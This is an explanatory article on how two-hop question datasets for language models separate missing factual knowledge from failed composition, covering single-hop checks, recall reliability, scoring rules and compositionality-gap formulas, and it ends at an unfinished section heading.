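# Separating missing knowledge from failed composition in two-hop question datasets

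## Two-hop questions and what a right or wrong answer can mean

Answering a two-hop question requires two facts, the first of which identifies the subject of the second. For example, someone answering "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" recalls that John Lennon performed "Imagine", then that Lennon's spouse was Yoko Ono. The question names neither person. Researchers ask large language models (programs that learn to predict text from very large collections of it) such questions to test whether they can combine two facts they learned separately.

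A model can write a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning before the answer, so that Lennon's name appears before Ono's. Or it can give a latent answer, replying "Yoko Ono" at once without writing the intermediate step. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) illustrate the contrast with this same question in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, and note that models often fail when they have to answer immediately.

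Latent answers to two-hop questions are hard to interpret. If a model wrongly names the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", it may never have learned whom Lennon married, or it may have learned both that he performed the song and that he married Yoko Ono, but failed to combine the two facts. A correct answer may come from combining them, or from training text that paired "Imagine" with "Yoko Ono" so often that the model could answer without identifying Lennon.

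The usual notation writes a fact as a triplet, such as (Imagine, performer, John Lennon), and treats the relation in the middle as a function:

- $r_1(e_1) = e_2$: performer(Imagine) = John Lennon
- $r_2(e_2) = e_3$: spouse(John Lennon) = Yoko Ono
- $r_2(r_1(e_1)) = e_3$: spouse(performer(Imagine)) = Yoko Ono

The question names the head entity $e_1$ but not the bridge entity $e_2$, which links the two facts. The answer entity is $e_3$. Each fact also has its own single-hop question: "Who is the performer of Imagine?" and "Who is the spouse of John Lennon?"

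Calling a relation a function is an idealisation, since a function has exactly one value for each input. Lennon married twice, first to Cynthia Powell, and many other people have recorded "Imagine". In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) address this by aiming for facts with either a single object or a best-known one, but they concede that real-world knowledge rarely meets that condition strictly.

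### Generating questions from a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph is a database of such triplets. Wikidata, which volunteers edit, is a common choice. Whenever the object of one fact is the subject of another, the two facts yield a two-hop question. Yang and colleagues, for example, built the TwoHopFact dataset this way in February 2024.

They first picked relations by hand, favouring ones that usually have a single value. This gave them 19 ways of describing a bridge entity, such as the singer of a song or the country with a particular national anthem. They then added relations that suit each kind of entity. For example, a singer has a mother and a birth city, and a game developer has a headquarters and perhaps a stock exchange. This produced 52 composition types, and they wrote a Wikidata query by hand for each. They preferred entities with many reference links, as a proxy for being well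 known, removed pairs in which the head and the bridge were the same entity, and cut examples from types that had too many. For relations that change, such as who runs a company, they used the value on 1 January 2022 to suit the training period of the LLaMA-2 models they were testing.

Two templates turn the triplets into English. The first describes the bridge entity through the head entity, as in "the author of the novel ...", and the second expresses the second relation, as in "... was born in the city of". Filling the first template with *Ubik* and inserting the result into the second gives the two-hop prompt "The author of the novel Ubik was born in the city of", which the model has to complete with "Chicago". Inserting the name Philip K. Dick into the second template instead gives the single-hop prompt for the second fact. The two prompts differ only in how they refer to Dick, which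 makes the comparison fairly clean.

The finished dataset has 45,595 such pairs, spread unevenly across question types. For example, 3,761 are about the country where a video game's developer has its headquarters, and 31 are about the spouse of an organisation's CEO. In about half of the prompts, the bridge is either the developer of a game or the author of a novel, so an average over the dataset largely reflects those two kinds of bridge.

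Each pair includes a single-hop question for only the second fact. Checking both facts separately requires a single-hop question for the first one too, which *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) adds. Its 82,020 queries, including the one about "Imagine", also come from Wikidata, but Biran and colleagues started with the bridge entities. They sampled entities with many Wikidata statements, then looked for a fact on either side of each.

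### Sorting the answers

Suppose a model gives latent answers to 100 two-hop questions, and also answers both single-hop questions behind each one. Take two right single-hop answers as a sign that it knows both facts. (This is the single-hop check.) The numbers here are invented:

| | Two-hop answer right | Two-hop answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model knows both facts | 24 | 36 | 60 |
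| Model lacks at least one fact | 6 | 34 | 40 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Raw accuracy is 30%. The composition rate, the share of two-hop questions answered correctly among those whose two facts the model knows, is 24 out of 60, or 40%. Of the 70 errors, 34 fall under missing knowledge and 36 under failed composition. A composition rate of 40% is plausible. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) tested models from the Llama 3 family on four kinds of two-step task and found that the smallest model failed on 72% of the cases where it could do both steps, and the largest on 39%.

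Raw accuracy combines the two rows. In the example it is 0.6 × 40% plus 0.4 × 15%, or 30%, where 15% is the model's success rate when it lacks a fact (6 out of 40). If we use more obscure entities, so that the model knows both facts in only 30 of the 100 questions, and the 40% and 15% stay the same, raw accuracy drops to 22.5%. Someone who looked only at the total would wrongly conclude that the model had become worse at joining facts.

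The bottom left cell is hard to explain, because a model that lacks a fact should not be able to reach the answer. In practice, this cell can be large. Tang, Ng and Tung (2020), in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer the Single-Hop Sub-Questions?*, tested three older question-answering systems on 1,000 questions about Wikipedia articles. They scored the two sub-questions separately, so their table has eight rows. One system, DFGN, answered 58.1% of the two-hop questions correctly, but it answered both the two-hop question and its two sub-questions correctly in only 23.0% of cases. So 60% of its correct two-hop answers came with at least one failed sub-question. For the other two systems, the figure was about half.

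For example, Tang and colleagues asked a system in what year Guns N' Roses did a promotion for a film starring Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York detective. It correctly answered 1999, but when asked the sub-question about the film, it named *True Lies* instead of *End of Days*. It had probably matched the band's name to a nearby date. These systems were given the relevant paragraphs, so this was a failure of reading, whereas the "Imagine" question tests recall. The logic of the table applies to both.

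Some of the 6 may be lucky guesses, which are likely when the answer is a country and half the plausible answers are the United States. In others, the model may recall the whole combination, going directly from "Imagine" to "Yoko Ono". In others, the question reveals the answer. For example, TwoHopFact contains the prompt "The president of Somalia was born in the country of", which a model can correctly complete with "Somalia" without knowing who the president is.

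Or the model may have known both facts, and the single-hop check failed to detect it. The scoring rule alone can cause this. When Tang and colleagues accepted answers that partly matched the expected wording, the share of DFGN's right answers with a failed sub-question fell from 60% to 49%. Strict scoring therefore explains some of the apparent missing knowledge. Much of it remains unexplained, but the bottom row can't be read as a measure of missing knowledge alone.

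### Spurious successes and spurious failures

Whatever produced the 6 right answers also operates when the model has both facts. Suppose it works equally well in the top row, for 15% of the questions. Then the model would get 9 of those 60 right without composition, and as few as 15 of the 24 right answers would depend on it, a rate of 25% instead of 40%. This correction is rough. It is too small if the facts a model recalls well also tend to be about entities that appear together in its training text, which seems likely, but it could also be too large if several of the 6 were mistakes in the single-hop check.

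Some evidence from inside models suggests that the right answers in the top row are produced in different ways. Khandelwal and Pavlick studied only cases where a small Llama 3 model got both steps and the combination right. They used the logit lens, a method that translates a model's intermediate states into the words they most resemble. When the model had to give the Spanish for the opposite of an English word, the English opposite appeared partway through the computation, but when it had to give the birth year of a film's director, the director never appeared. In 82% of individual cases, the trace of the intermediate step was either very weak or strong.

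The bridge entity may have played a part even when the logit lens finds no trace of it, since the lens can only detect information in a certain form. But a second method gave similar results, so the lens's limitations probably don't explain the whole pattern. A direct route from film to year may be a reliable association rather than a guess, but it still differs from joining two facts, and the outcome table cannot distinguish the two.

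Balesni and colleagues name these errors of interpretation. They use "spurious success" for a right answer that the model reaches without joining the facts, and "spurious failure" for a wrong answer caused by the test rather than by an inability to join facts. Spurious successes can appear in both rows of the table, but the single-hop check removes only those in the bottom row.

Spurious failures inflate the 36. A model that answers "Cynthia Powell" to the "Imagine" question has arguably joined two true facts, but the marking scheme counts the answer as a failure. Balesni and colleagues worry more about artificial experiments. They taught models invented facts, and the models' latent answers were no better than chance when both facts in a question were invented. In a separate experiment that combined an invented fact with one the model already knew, the latent answers were right about 20%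 of the time. Someone who ran only the first experiment could easily have concluded that models cannot compose facts at all.

### Why the cases need separating

The two kinds of failure need different remedies. If the model learned every fact it lacked for the 100 questions but still joined facts at a 40% rate, raw accuracy would rise from 30% to just 40%, because most of the 34 errors that went with missing knowledge would become failures of composition. Fixing composition without adding any facts would raise accuracy to 66%.

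Researchers trying to fix failed composition therefore change something other than which facts the model knows. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found that the failure persisted in models with 97% accuracy on single-hop questions. Adding training text that combines facts helped with new questions about people who appeared in such text, but never with questions about people who did not. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, changed the architecture instead. They trained small models on artificial facts and found that the models could not use a fact as the second hop if it had appeared in training only on its own. Running the computation through the same layers twice brought a large improvement. A simpler option is to let the model write out its steps, which *Do Language Models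 Reason Across Languages?* (2026) tries on the questions where a model gets both sub-questions right but the two-hop question wrong (up to 18% in its tests).

Researchers who study models' internals depend on this sorting even more directly. Biran and colleagues wanted to know why composition fails, so they collected two-hop questions that a model got wrong despite answering both single-hop questions correctly. They suspected that the model identifies Lennon too late, after the layers that could have supplied his spouse. To test this, they copied an internal state from a later layer into an earlier one and reran the model from there. In up to 66% of the failures, some choice of layers produced the right answer. That figure is an upper bound, since it counts a question if any choice works. It would be much less informative if the collection had included questions where the model had never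 stored the name of Lennon's spouse, because rerunning layers cannot retrieve a missing fact.

Other researchers use two-hop questions to measure how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down. Balesni and colleagues argue that if models have to write out their steps to complete a complicated task, the people overseeing them can read those steps and catch bad intentions. The amount of reasoning models can do unwritten has been growing. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that, without writing out their reasoning, GPT-4 answered 9.7% of two-hop questions correctly and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%. In September 2026, Subramani tested two OpenAI models on 24 prompts and judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could chain roughly two or three facts, and GPT-6 Astra four or five (*GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*).

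All of these are raw accuracies or impressions based on them. Greenblatt built the questions from facts that models should know and tried to block shortcuts, so the 60% score is much harder to attribute to shortcuts than a similar score on TwoHopFact would be. Subramani's harder prompts include some fairly rare facts, so when Astra gets one wrong, it may be because it doesn't know a fact rather than because of the length of the chain.

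## What it takes to say that a model knows a fact

The single-hop check counts a fact as known when the model gives one right answer to one question about it. Suppose a model answers "Yoko Ono" when someone asks who John Lennon's spouse was. It might give that name however people word the question, or it might give it for this wording and "Cynthia Powell" for the next. And a model that gets the question wrong might still have completed a biography of Lennon with the right name. So saying that a model knows a fact can mean at least three things:

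- The fact is stored. Some prompt, such as the opening of a text that states the fact, leads the model to produce it.
- The model can recall the fact under one wording.
- The model recalls the fact reliably, whatever the wording.

A single question tests recall under only one wording. Researchers who take a right answer as reliable recall will underestimate how well models combine facts. They will also underestimate how much models know if they take a wrong answer to mean that the model never stored the fact.

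### Scoring a single-hop question

In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) used a typical version of the check for a dataset called SOCRATES. They wrote four templates for each relation and picked one at random for each fact, giving prompts such as "Ryan Cayabyab's year of birth is". The model completed each prompt once. For open models they used greedy decoding, which takes the most probable next piece of text at every step, so repeating a prompt would produce the same answer.

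A program then compares the completion with the accepted answers, which are all the names Wikidata gives for the entity. It puts everything in lower case, strips accents and articles, and replaces punctuation with spaces. The completion passes if any accepted name occurs anywhere in it as a whole word or phrase. This is usually called normalised exact match, although it is closer to searching for a name in a text. The leniency is useful because many models keep generating text after the answer. One completed a sentence about a Cambodian university with "Cambodia" and then started repeating the sentence.

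This method sometimes rejects right answers because Wikidata's answer lists have gaps and errors. Yang and colleagues found that when every open model failed a single-hop question, either the answer list was faulty or the fact was obscure, and they dropped all such cases. This is a reasonable clean-up, but it also removes the facts that models are most likely to lack.

The second single-hop question and the two-hop question share the same list of accepted answers, which limits the harm that a gap in the list does to the composition rate. If the list for Yoko Ono lacks the form of the name that a model uses, the model is marked wrong on both questions. The two-hop question is then left out of the calculation instead of counting as a failed composition.

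The method also accepts wrong answers. In SOCRATES, the accepted names for the golfer Jack Nicklaus include "Bear", so a completion that mentions any bear would pass. More commonly, a model answers a prompt about a national anthem with a numbered list of anthems, one of which is right. Yang and colleagues exclude such lists, but a lucky guess is harder to detect. Suppose a model knows 70% of the birth countries in a dataset and answers "United States" for the rest, which is right a third of the time. It passes on 80% of the facts, and an eighth of those passes are guesses. If the guessed fact is the first hop, the model will probably miss the two-hop answer, which will look like failed composition. A guess that is right for the second hop may also produce the right two-hop answer.

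Many researchers now use a language model as the judge because it can recognise paraphrases. *Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compared such a judge with a human on 225 answers. The human agreed with 89% of the judge's acceptances, but the judge accepted only about 57% of the answers that the human accepted. The judge also accepted "early 17th century" when the correct answer was 1608. The sample was chosen to include many borderline cases, so the judge is presumably more accurate on ordinary answers. Still, a judge this strict would mark models wrong on many facts that they know.

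### Facts that a model recalls only some of the time

Even if scoring were perfect, a model would still recall some facts on one occasion and not on another. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, paraphrased benchmark questions, discarded paraphrases whose meaning had shifted, and put the rest to 13 models without any randomness in the decoding. On SimpleQA, a hard set of short factual questions, GPT-3.5 got 9.1% right in the original wording and an average of 7.1% across all wordings. Although these scores are close, the verdict varied with the wording on 40% of the questions. That figure exaggerates the instability of the model's knowledge, because "not attempted" was a separate verdict, so a switch between a wrong answer and no answer counts as a difference. Faghih and colleagues therefore also distinguish the questions that a model gets right under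 at least one wording from those it gets right under every wording. A right answer to a single wording doesn't show whether the model would get the question right under every wording.

In an invented example, a model always recalls half of all facts and recalls each of the rest 50% of the time. It combines facts perfectly, so it answers a two-hop question correctly whenever it recalls both facts.

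Take 100 facts and ask about each one once. All 50 reliable facts pass, and so do about 25 of the unreliable ones, so a third of the facts that pass are unreliable. The chance that the model recalls such a fact again, when it comes up in the two-hop question, is

$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{5}{6}.$$

If a model never fails to join two facts but gets each fact right only 5/6 of the time, independently, it answers $(5/6)^2$, or 69%, of two-hop questions correctly. The other 31% look like failures to join the facts.

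If the test instead requires right answers to four paraphrases, an unreliable fact passes with probability $(1/2)^4 = 1/16$, so only about 3 of the 50 pass. The share of unreliable facts among those that pass falls to 1 in 17, the chance of recalling a fact again rises to 33/34, and the apparent failure rate falls to about 6%. In general, after $k$ right answers the share of unreliable facts is $1/(2^k+1)$.

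| Right answers required per fact | Two-hop questions that pass the check | Apparent composition failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 31% |
| 2 | 39% | 19% |
| 4 | 28% | 6% |
| 8 | 25% | 0.4% |

A stricter check leaves fewer questions, and they are less representative because the facts that pass tend to be about popular entities.

The calculation makes two assumptions that are not quite true. It assumes that the two facts behind a question are reliable or unreliable independently of each other, and that every attempt to recall an unreliable fact, including the attempt within the two-hop question, is a separate coin toss. If the two facts were always both reliable or both unreliable, as they might be when the whole question is about an obscure person, the 31% would be 15%. If the four paraphrases were so similar that the model got either all or none of them right, four correct answers would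 be no stronger evidence than one, and the failure rate would stay at 31%. In SOCRATES, each two-hop question reuses the wording of its two single-hop questions, which should make a model's recall in the two settings more alike and the bias smaller.

Checking each fact once is still common. In *Omanic* (2026), models that had to answer directly got only about 60% of the multi-hop questions right, even when they had answered every single-hop question correctly. Unreliable recall may explain some of the remaining 40%, more so in longer chains. With the invented facts above, a four-hop question would appear to fail 52% of the time. But unreliable recall can't explain every such gap. With the 97% single-hop accuracy that Karmim and colleagues reported, it should cause at most about 6% of two-hop questions to fail, but far more did.

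### The double-gate protocol

Yu and colleagues put the stricter check into practice. Their double-gate protocol works as follows:

1. Split the question into the facts it requires, and write four wordings of a question about each fact.
2. Keep the question only if the model answers every wording for every fact correctly.
3. Ask about each fact again, this time in the form in which it enters the full question, and keep the question only if all of these answers are right too.
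4. Ask the full question. The share of surviving questions that the model gets wrong is the residual composition failure rate.

They applied this to 390 questions built from 79 facts about historical events, mostly dates. Each question requires between 2 and 11 facts, a number they call its depth.

Checking each fact with several wordings removed 15–44% (depending on the model) of the questions that would have passed an ordinary check with one question per fact. The ordinary check would have given failure rates 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points higher. This bias is much smaller than in the invented example, where going from one answer to four removed half the questions and cut the failure rate by 25 points. If a third of the questions drop out and the failure rate falls by 5 points, the discarded questions failed only about 15 points more often than the remaining ones. So unreliable recall probably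 wasn't the main reason for failure on this benchmark.

Three models that were similarly good at recalling the facts failed on 0%, 12% and 47% of the questions that survived at depth 2. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to training. Qwen3-8B learned through reinforcement learning that rewarded right final answers, whereas DeepHermes-3 learned by imitating written reasoning, although the two also started from different base models. The table also gives the exact 95% interval for each rate and the results on a larger set of short questions, which Yu and colleagues built from 113 facts that Qwen3, Qwen2.5 and a Mistral model all recalled reliably.

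| Model | Stability of facts | Wrong at depth 2 | 95% interval | Wrong on the larger set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 87.7% | 0 of 17 (0%) | 0–20% | 0 of 360 (0%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.9% | 3 of 25 (12%) | 3–31% | 39 of 360 (11%) |
| DeepHermes-3 | 88.0% | 9 of 19 (47%) | 24–71% | 59 of 360 (16%) |

With so few questions, the difference between 0% and 12% is only three wrong answers, which could easily be due to chance. The difference between 0% and 47% is too large for chance to explain easily. But DeepHermes failed only 16% of the time on the larger set, so the ranking looks more trustworthy than the size of the gap.

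The questions also don't require the model to follow a chain from one entity to the next. At depth 2, the model always has to put two events in order, as in "which came first, the telephone or flight?" Both events appear in the question, so the model never has to identify an unnamed bridge entity. It also has a 50% chance of guessing right, so a failure rate of 47% is about what guessing would produce. Yu and colleagues included these pairs as an easy control, with events more than 50 years apart. The deeper questions involve ranking several events, or finding those that fall after a date or within an interval. The prompt also allows one to four sentences of reasoning, so the answers don't depend on latent reasoning alone. The protocol would work just as well for questions like the one about "Imagine", but these failure rates are weak evidence of how models would do on them.

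Some of the failures are probably spurious, because some questions have more than one correct answer. One sample question asks which of four events occurred between the end of the First World War and the moon landing, and the options include both the discovery of penicillin and the Cuban Missile Crisis, which are both correct. In a companion set, Qwen3 had to name an event between Sputnik 1 and the moon landing. It chose Yuri Gagarin's flight, which is correct, but the expected answer was the Cuban Missile Crisis. The judge is also strict, and can mark a correct final answer wrong even after the model has passed every check on the facts.

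The protocol also requires the model to recall each fact under several wordings but gives it only one attempt at the full question. When Yu and colleagues put 122 surviving questions to Qwen2.5 in three prompt formats, it gave the same answer in all three for only 24 of them. Its accuracy was 26% when the prompt invited a few sentences of reasoning and 16% with a plain question, largely because it declined to answer the plain question far more often. A model's ability to combine facts can evidently be as sensitive to the prompt as its ability to recall them. Asking each two-hop question in several wordings would show how much of the failure rate comes from this sensitivity.

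Finally, Yu and colleagues tested three base models, which are trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions. All three had stability scores below 15%, and fewer than five questions survived at any depth. Yu and colleagues conclude that these models lack the knowledge, but this seems doubtful. Qwen2.5-7B scored 14% as a base model and 90% after instruction training, which probably didn't teach it dates such as when the telephone was invented. More likely, the base model had stored most of these dates but was bad at producing them in reply to a question.

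### Facts that are stored but not recalled

To distinguish these cases, researchers need a test for storage that doesn't depend on answering questions. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, use the text that probably exposed the model to the fact in training. One of their 2,150 facts from Wikipedia is that three former members of the band Friends Again formed Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. They gave the model the article up to the word "bassist" and let it continue. In a second version, they added a question about the bassist's name after the same passage, because models trained for conversation don't always continue a text as expected.

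They sampled eight answers to each prompt $q$ and calculated the share that were right, leaving out answers that were only partly right or impossible to grade:

$$g(q) = \frac{\text{right answers}}{\text{right answers} + \text{wrong answers}}$$

A fact counts as stored ("encoded" in the paper's terminology) if $g(q) > 0.5$ for at least one of the two prompts that include the passage. It counts as known if $g(q) > 0.5$ for all four questions that omit the passage. Two of these are wordings of the direct question, which follows the order of the source text and asks for the bassist. The other two are wordings of the reverse question, which gives the bassist and asks for the band.

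The strongest of the 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts. But they failed to recall 26–34% of them when they answered without reasoning first, and still failed on 11–12% when they reasoned. Smaller models more often lacked the facts themselves. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that were not stored fell from 85% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter model, while the share of errors that came from failed recall grew with model size.

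A passage of about a hundred words might help a model infer the answer rather than remember it, which would make the storage figures too high. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable answers, and the smallest Gemma model failed on most of the facts, which suggests that the passages contain few clues. A stronger model could still infer more from the same clues, so 95–98% is best treated as a high estimate.

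Popularity had a much larger effect on recall than on storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. It directly recalled 84.6% of the stored popular facts and 63.3% of the stored rare ones. So a strong model that fails a single-hop question about an obscure person has often stored the fact.

The direction of the question also mattered. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when the question followed the order of the text, and 74% when it was reversed. With multiple-choice questions, this gap disappeared or shrank sharply for all 13 models, and nine did better on the reversed questions, so the models could recognise answers they could not produce.

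In a two-hop dataset, a single-hop question should therefore run in the same direction as the hop it is meant to check. A model that can name the performer of "Imagine" but can't name a song from a description of its performer has all it needs for the first hop. Calderon and colleagues would count the fact as unknown, because their definition requires both directions. Their 26–34% is therefore too high an estimate of the share of facts that would be unavailable in a two-hop question, which uses each fact in only one direction.

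Calderon and colleagues' definition is too lenient for this purpose in another respect. A fact that a model recalls 60% of the time will usually count as known, because the model only has to be right in more than half of the samples. A model that combined two such facts perfectly would still get only 36% of its two-hop answers right. They also tried thresholds as high as 0.99 and reached the same broad conclusions, so a study of composition could use a stricter threshold.

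They found no significant difference between wordings in 104 statistical tests. These tests compared success rates across the whole set of facts, and Faghih and colleagues, whose results seem to contradict theirs, also found that overall accuracy changed little, typically by no more than 5 points. The average does not change if as many answers go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Taking a majority of eight samples also reduces the effect of close calls, which a single greedy answer would turn into a plain right or wrong. The single-hop check judges each fact separately, so it depends on changes in individual answers rather than on the average.

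### Supplying the start of the answer

A second way to look for stored facts is to give the model a hint. Language models write in tokens, pieces of text ranging from a single character to a whole word. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, inserted the first token of the correct answer at the start of a model's reply and let the model finish. They tested 16 open models with 270 million to 72 billion parameters and left out questions with one-token answers. Depending on the model, the hint corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions. Random first tokens lowered accuracy in every model.

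One objection is that the hint contains information, so someone who doesn't know which city hosted the 1900 Olympics might well guess Paris after hearing that it starts with "P". Sok and colleagues address this in two ways.

First, they let the models reason through each question 16 times without a hint and checked whether at least one attempt reached the right answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, this happened for 77% of the errors that the hint had corrected, compared with 59% of all errors. For the 70B version, the figures were 62% and 47%. The overlap is suggestive, but one success in 16 is an easy test to pass. A model that guessed the right answer once in 20 attempts on average would pass it 56% of the time.

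The second test is more convincing. They took questions where the correct first token was not among the model's likely candidates, and paired ones that asked for the same type of answer, such as two questions about cities. They then gave the model each question with its correct first token and, separately, with its partner's, which was wrong for it. They compared cases where the model had given the two tokens about equal probability beforehand. If a hint only narrowed down the options, the model should continue as confidently from "L" for London as from "P" for Paris. The four models they tested were more confident after the correct token in 60–67% of cases, where 50% would mean no preference.

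On average, the models hold some information about answers they fail to give. For any individual fact this is weak evidence, since a model with no relevant knowledge would also favour the correct start half the time. The models also could not make much use of the information on their own. When Sok and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B try 36 possible first characters and choose the continuation it was most confident in, it gained little, because it was usually more confident in its own wrong start.

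Hints are a poor replacement for the single-hop check. If a dataset included every fact that a model could produce after a hint, it would include many lucky guesses, as well as facts that the model cannot retrieve when given only the two-hop question.

### Whether an unrecalled fact counts as missing

Suppose a model would complete a biography of John Lennon with Yoko Ono's name, but answers wrongly when asked who his spouse was. If it then also fails to name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", should we attribute that failure to missing knowledge?

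The best way to improve the model depends on whether it already stores the fact. If it already stores Lennon's marriage, more training text about him may not help much, but reasoning before answering might. In models trained to reason, this recovered 40–65% of the facts that were stored but not directly recalled, and at most a fifth of those that were not stored. Calderon and colleagues think reasoning mostly helps these models find the fact rather than work it out, because the facts in their benchmark don't require several steps.

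For someone measuring composition, it makes more sense to treat the fact as unavailable, because a model that can't name Lennon's spouse when asked directly has nothing to join. Counting every stored fact as known would turn ordinary lapses of recall into failures of composition. With GPT-5's 82.9% for direct questions, a model that joined facts perfectly would still appear to fail on 31% of two-hop questions, if its recall of the two facts were independent. (This happens to match the invented example.)

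For the same reason, a two-hop test of latent answers, given without prior reasoning, has to check the single-hop facts with latent answers too. In the strongest models, 10–20% of facts were accessible only with prior reasoning. If the single-hop check allows reasoning and the two-hop test does not, those facts will pass the check but be unavailable in the test. Suppose they make up 15% of the facts that pass. Because each two-hop question needs two facts, a model that composes perfectly would still appear to fail 28% of the time.

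No version of the check resolves one harder case. To answer the question about "Imagine", a model has to recall Lennon's spouse without seeing Lennon's name. If it has stored the marriage but can't retrieve it in this unusual context, one could call that a failure of recall. Researchers who study two-hop questions call it a failure of composition. Both descriptions may well fit the same event inside the model. The choice between them depends on the convention that a model has a fact available if it can recall it directly when the question names the subject. Under that convention, a fact the model can't recall even then counts as missing knowledge when calculating the composition rate, though a dataset that also tests for storage can report facts the model stored but can't recall separately from those it never learned.

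## What a failed composition is and how its rate is calculated

If a fact counts as available to a model only when the model can recall it directly, a failed composition is a wrong answer to a two-hop question from a model that answered both single-hop questions correctly. This definition covers every wrong answer left after researchers remove those due to missing knowledge, regardless of what happened inside the model. The failure rate depends on which questions they exclude and which total they divide by.

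### The compositionality gap

Khandelwal and Pavlick take the term "compositionality gap" from Ofir Press and colleagues, who tested GPT-3 models in 2022 on two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. Later papers use the term for at least three different quantities. In the earlier invented table of 100 two-hop questions, the model answered both single-hop questions correctly in 60 cases, but got the two-hop question wrong in 36 of those. Its raw two-hop accuracy was 30%. Suppose it also answered 77% of all single-hop questions correctly.

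| Description of the gap | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all questions | 36 / 100 | 36% |
| Share of the questions whose facts the model knows | 36 / 60 | 60% |
| Fall from single-hop to two-hop accuracy | 77% − 30% | 47 points |

Khandelwal and Pavlick's written definition reads like the top row, but their graph of results uses the middle row, as do the figures of 72% and 39% for the smallest and largest Llama 3 models. Yu and colleagues' description of the gap matches the bottom row. The top row measures composition poorly because a model that knows very little gets a small gap. If a model knew both facts behind only 10 of 100 questions and failed all 10, its gap would be 10%.

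The middle row is the composition rate subtracted from one. Write $K$ for the questions whose two facts the model knows and $R$ for the two-hop questions it answers correctly. Then

$$\text{composition rate} = \frac{|K \cap R|}{|K|}, \qquad \text{gap} = 1 - \frac{|K \cap R|}{|K|}.$$

It is also possible to measure a gap without deciding which facts a model knows. Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, paired school maths problems so that the answer to one became a number in the other, and let models write out their solutions. If a model solves a share $S_1$ of the first problems and $S_2$ of the second ones on their own, it should solve $S_1 \times S_2$ of the pairs. The reasoning gap is the difference from that expectation:

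$$\Delta = S_{\text{comp}} - S_1 \times S_2$$

A model that solves 90% of each kind alone and 70% of the pairs has a gap of −11 points.

This method has an advantage for facts that a model recalls only some of the time. The invented model always recalls half of all facts, recalls the rest 50% of the time, and never fails to join two facts. A single-hop check with one question per fact gave it an apparent failure rate of 31%. With this method, it scores 75% on each hop and the expected 56% (75% × 75%) on the pairs, so its gap is zero.

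Multiplying the two accuracies assumes that success on one hop is independent of success on the other. That is reasonable for unrelated maths problems, but a model asked about an obscure singer's mother may well know both facts or neither. If it knows each fact for the same 80% of questions, it has both facts for 80% of them, not the 64% that multiplication predicts. It could then fail to combine the facts in a fifth of those cases and still score 64%, so its score would match the prediction despite the failures.

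### Leaving out answers the model could have guessed

None of these formulas removes right answers that the model reached without joining the facts. For SOCRATES, Yang and colleagues therefore also gave each model ablated questions, with part of the content missing. Call a question guessable if the model still produces the right answer to an ablated version, and write $G$ for the set of guessable questions. Their measure, latent composability, leaves out a question if it is guessable and the model also answered the full version correctly:

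$$\text{latent composability} = \frac{|(K \cap R) \setminus G|}{|K \setminus (R \cap G)|}$$

Biran and colleagues drop every guessable question, whatever the model does with the full version. They don't report a composition rate, but their rule would give

$$\frac{|(K \cap R) \setminus G|}{|K \setminus G|}.$$

Suppose a model knows both facts behind 1,000 questions and answers 300 correctly. Of those 300, 150 are guessable, and so are 50 of the 700 it gets wrong. (A model can get a guessable question wrong when the full wording leads it to a different answer.)

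| Rule | Right answers kept | Questions kept | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop nothing | 300 | 1,000 | 30% |
| Drop guessable questions answered correctly | 150 | 850 | 17.6% |
| Drop all guessable questions | 150 | 800 | 18.75% |

Whether guessable answers are excluded matters far more here than which rule is used to exclude them. But the difference between the two rules grows with the number of guessable questions the model gets wrong. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 questions are guessable, and the model gets 300 of them right and 200 wrong. It also gets 200 of the other 500 right. Dropping all guessable questions gives an accuracy of 40%, and dropping only the guessable questions it gets right gives 29%.

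Latent composability can never be the higher of the two rates, because it has the same numerator and at least as large a denominator. It excludes guessable questions that the model answers correctly but keeps those it gets wrong. Keeping the failures is defensible because a wrong answer can't be a spurious success, and the resulting estimate is cautious if the aim is to show that models can compose facts without shortcuts. If the aim is to show that they can't, the estimate is biased towards that conclusion. Dropping all guessable questions seems better for that purpose, because whether a question is dropped doesn't depend on the answer being scored.

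A model may also have composed an answer that it could have guessed. If it composed answers at the same 18.75% rate in the first example's guessable group, about 38 of the 150 discarded answers would be compositions. Biran and colleagues' rule would still give the right overall rate, because it also discards that group's failures to compose. The rate would be wrong if guessable questions were easier or harder to compose than the rest.

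### Why models are scored on different questions

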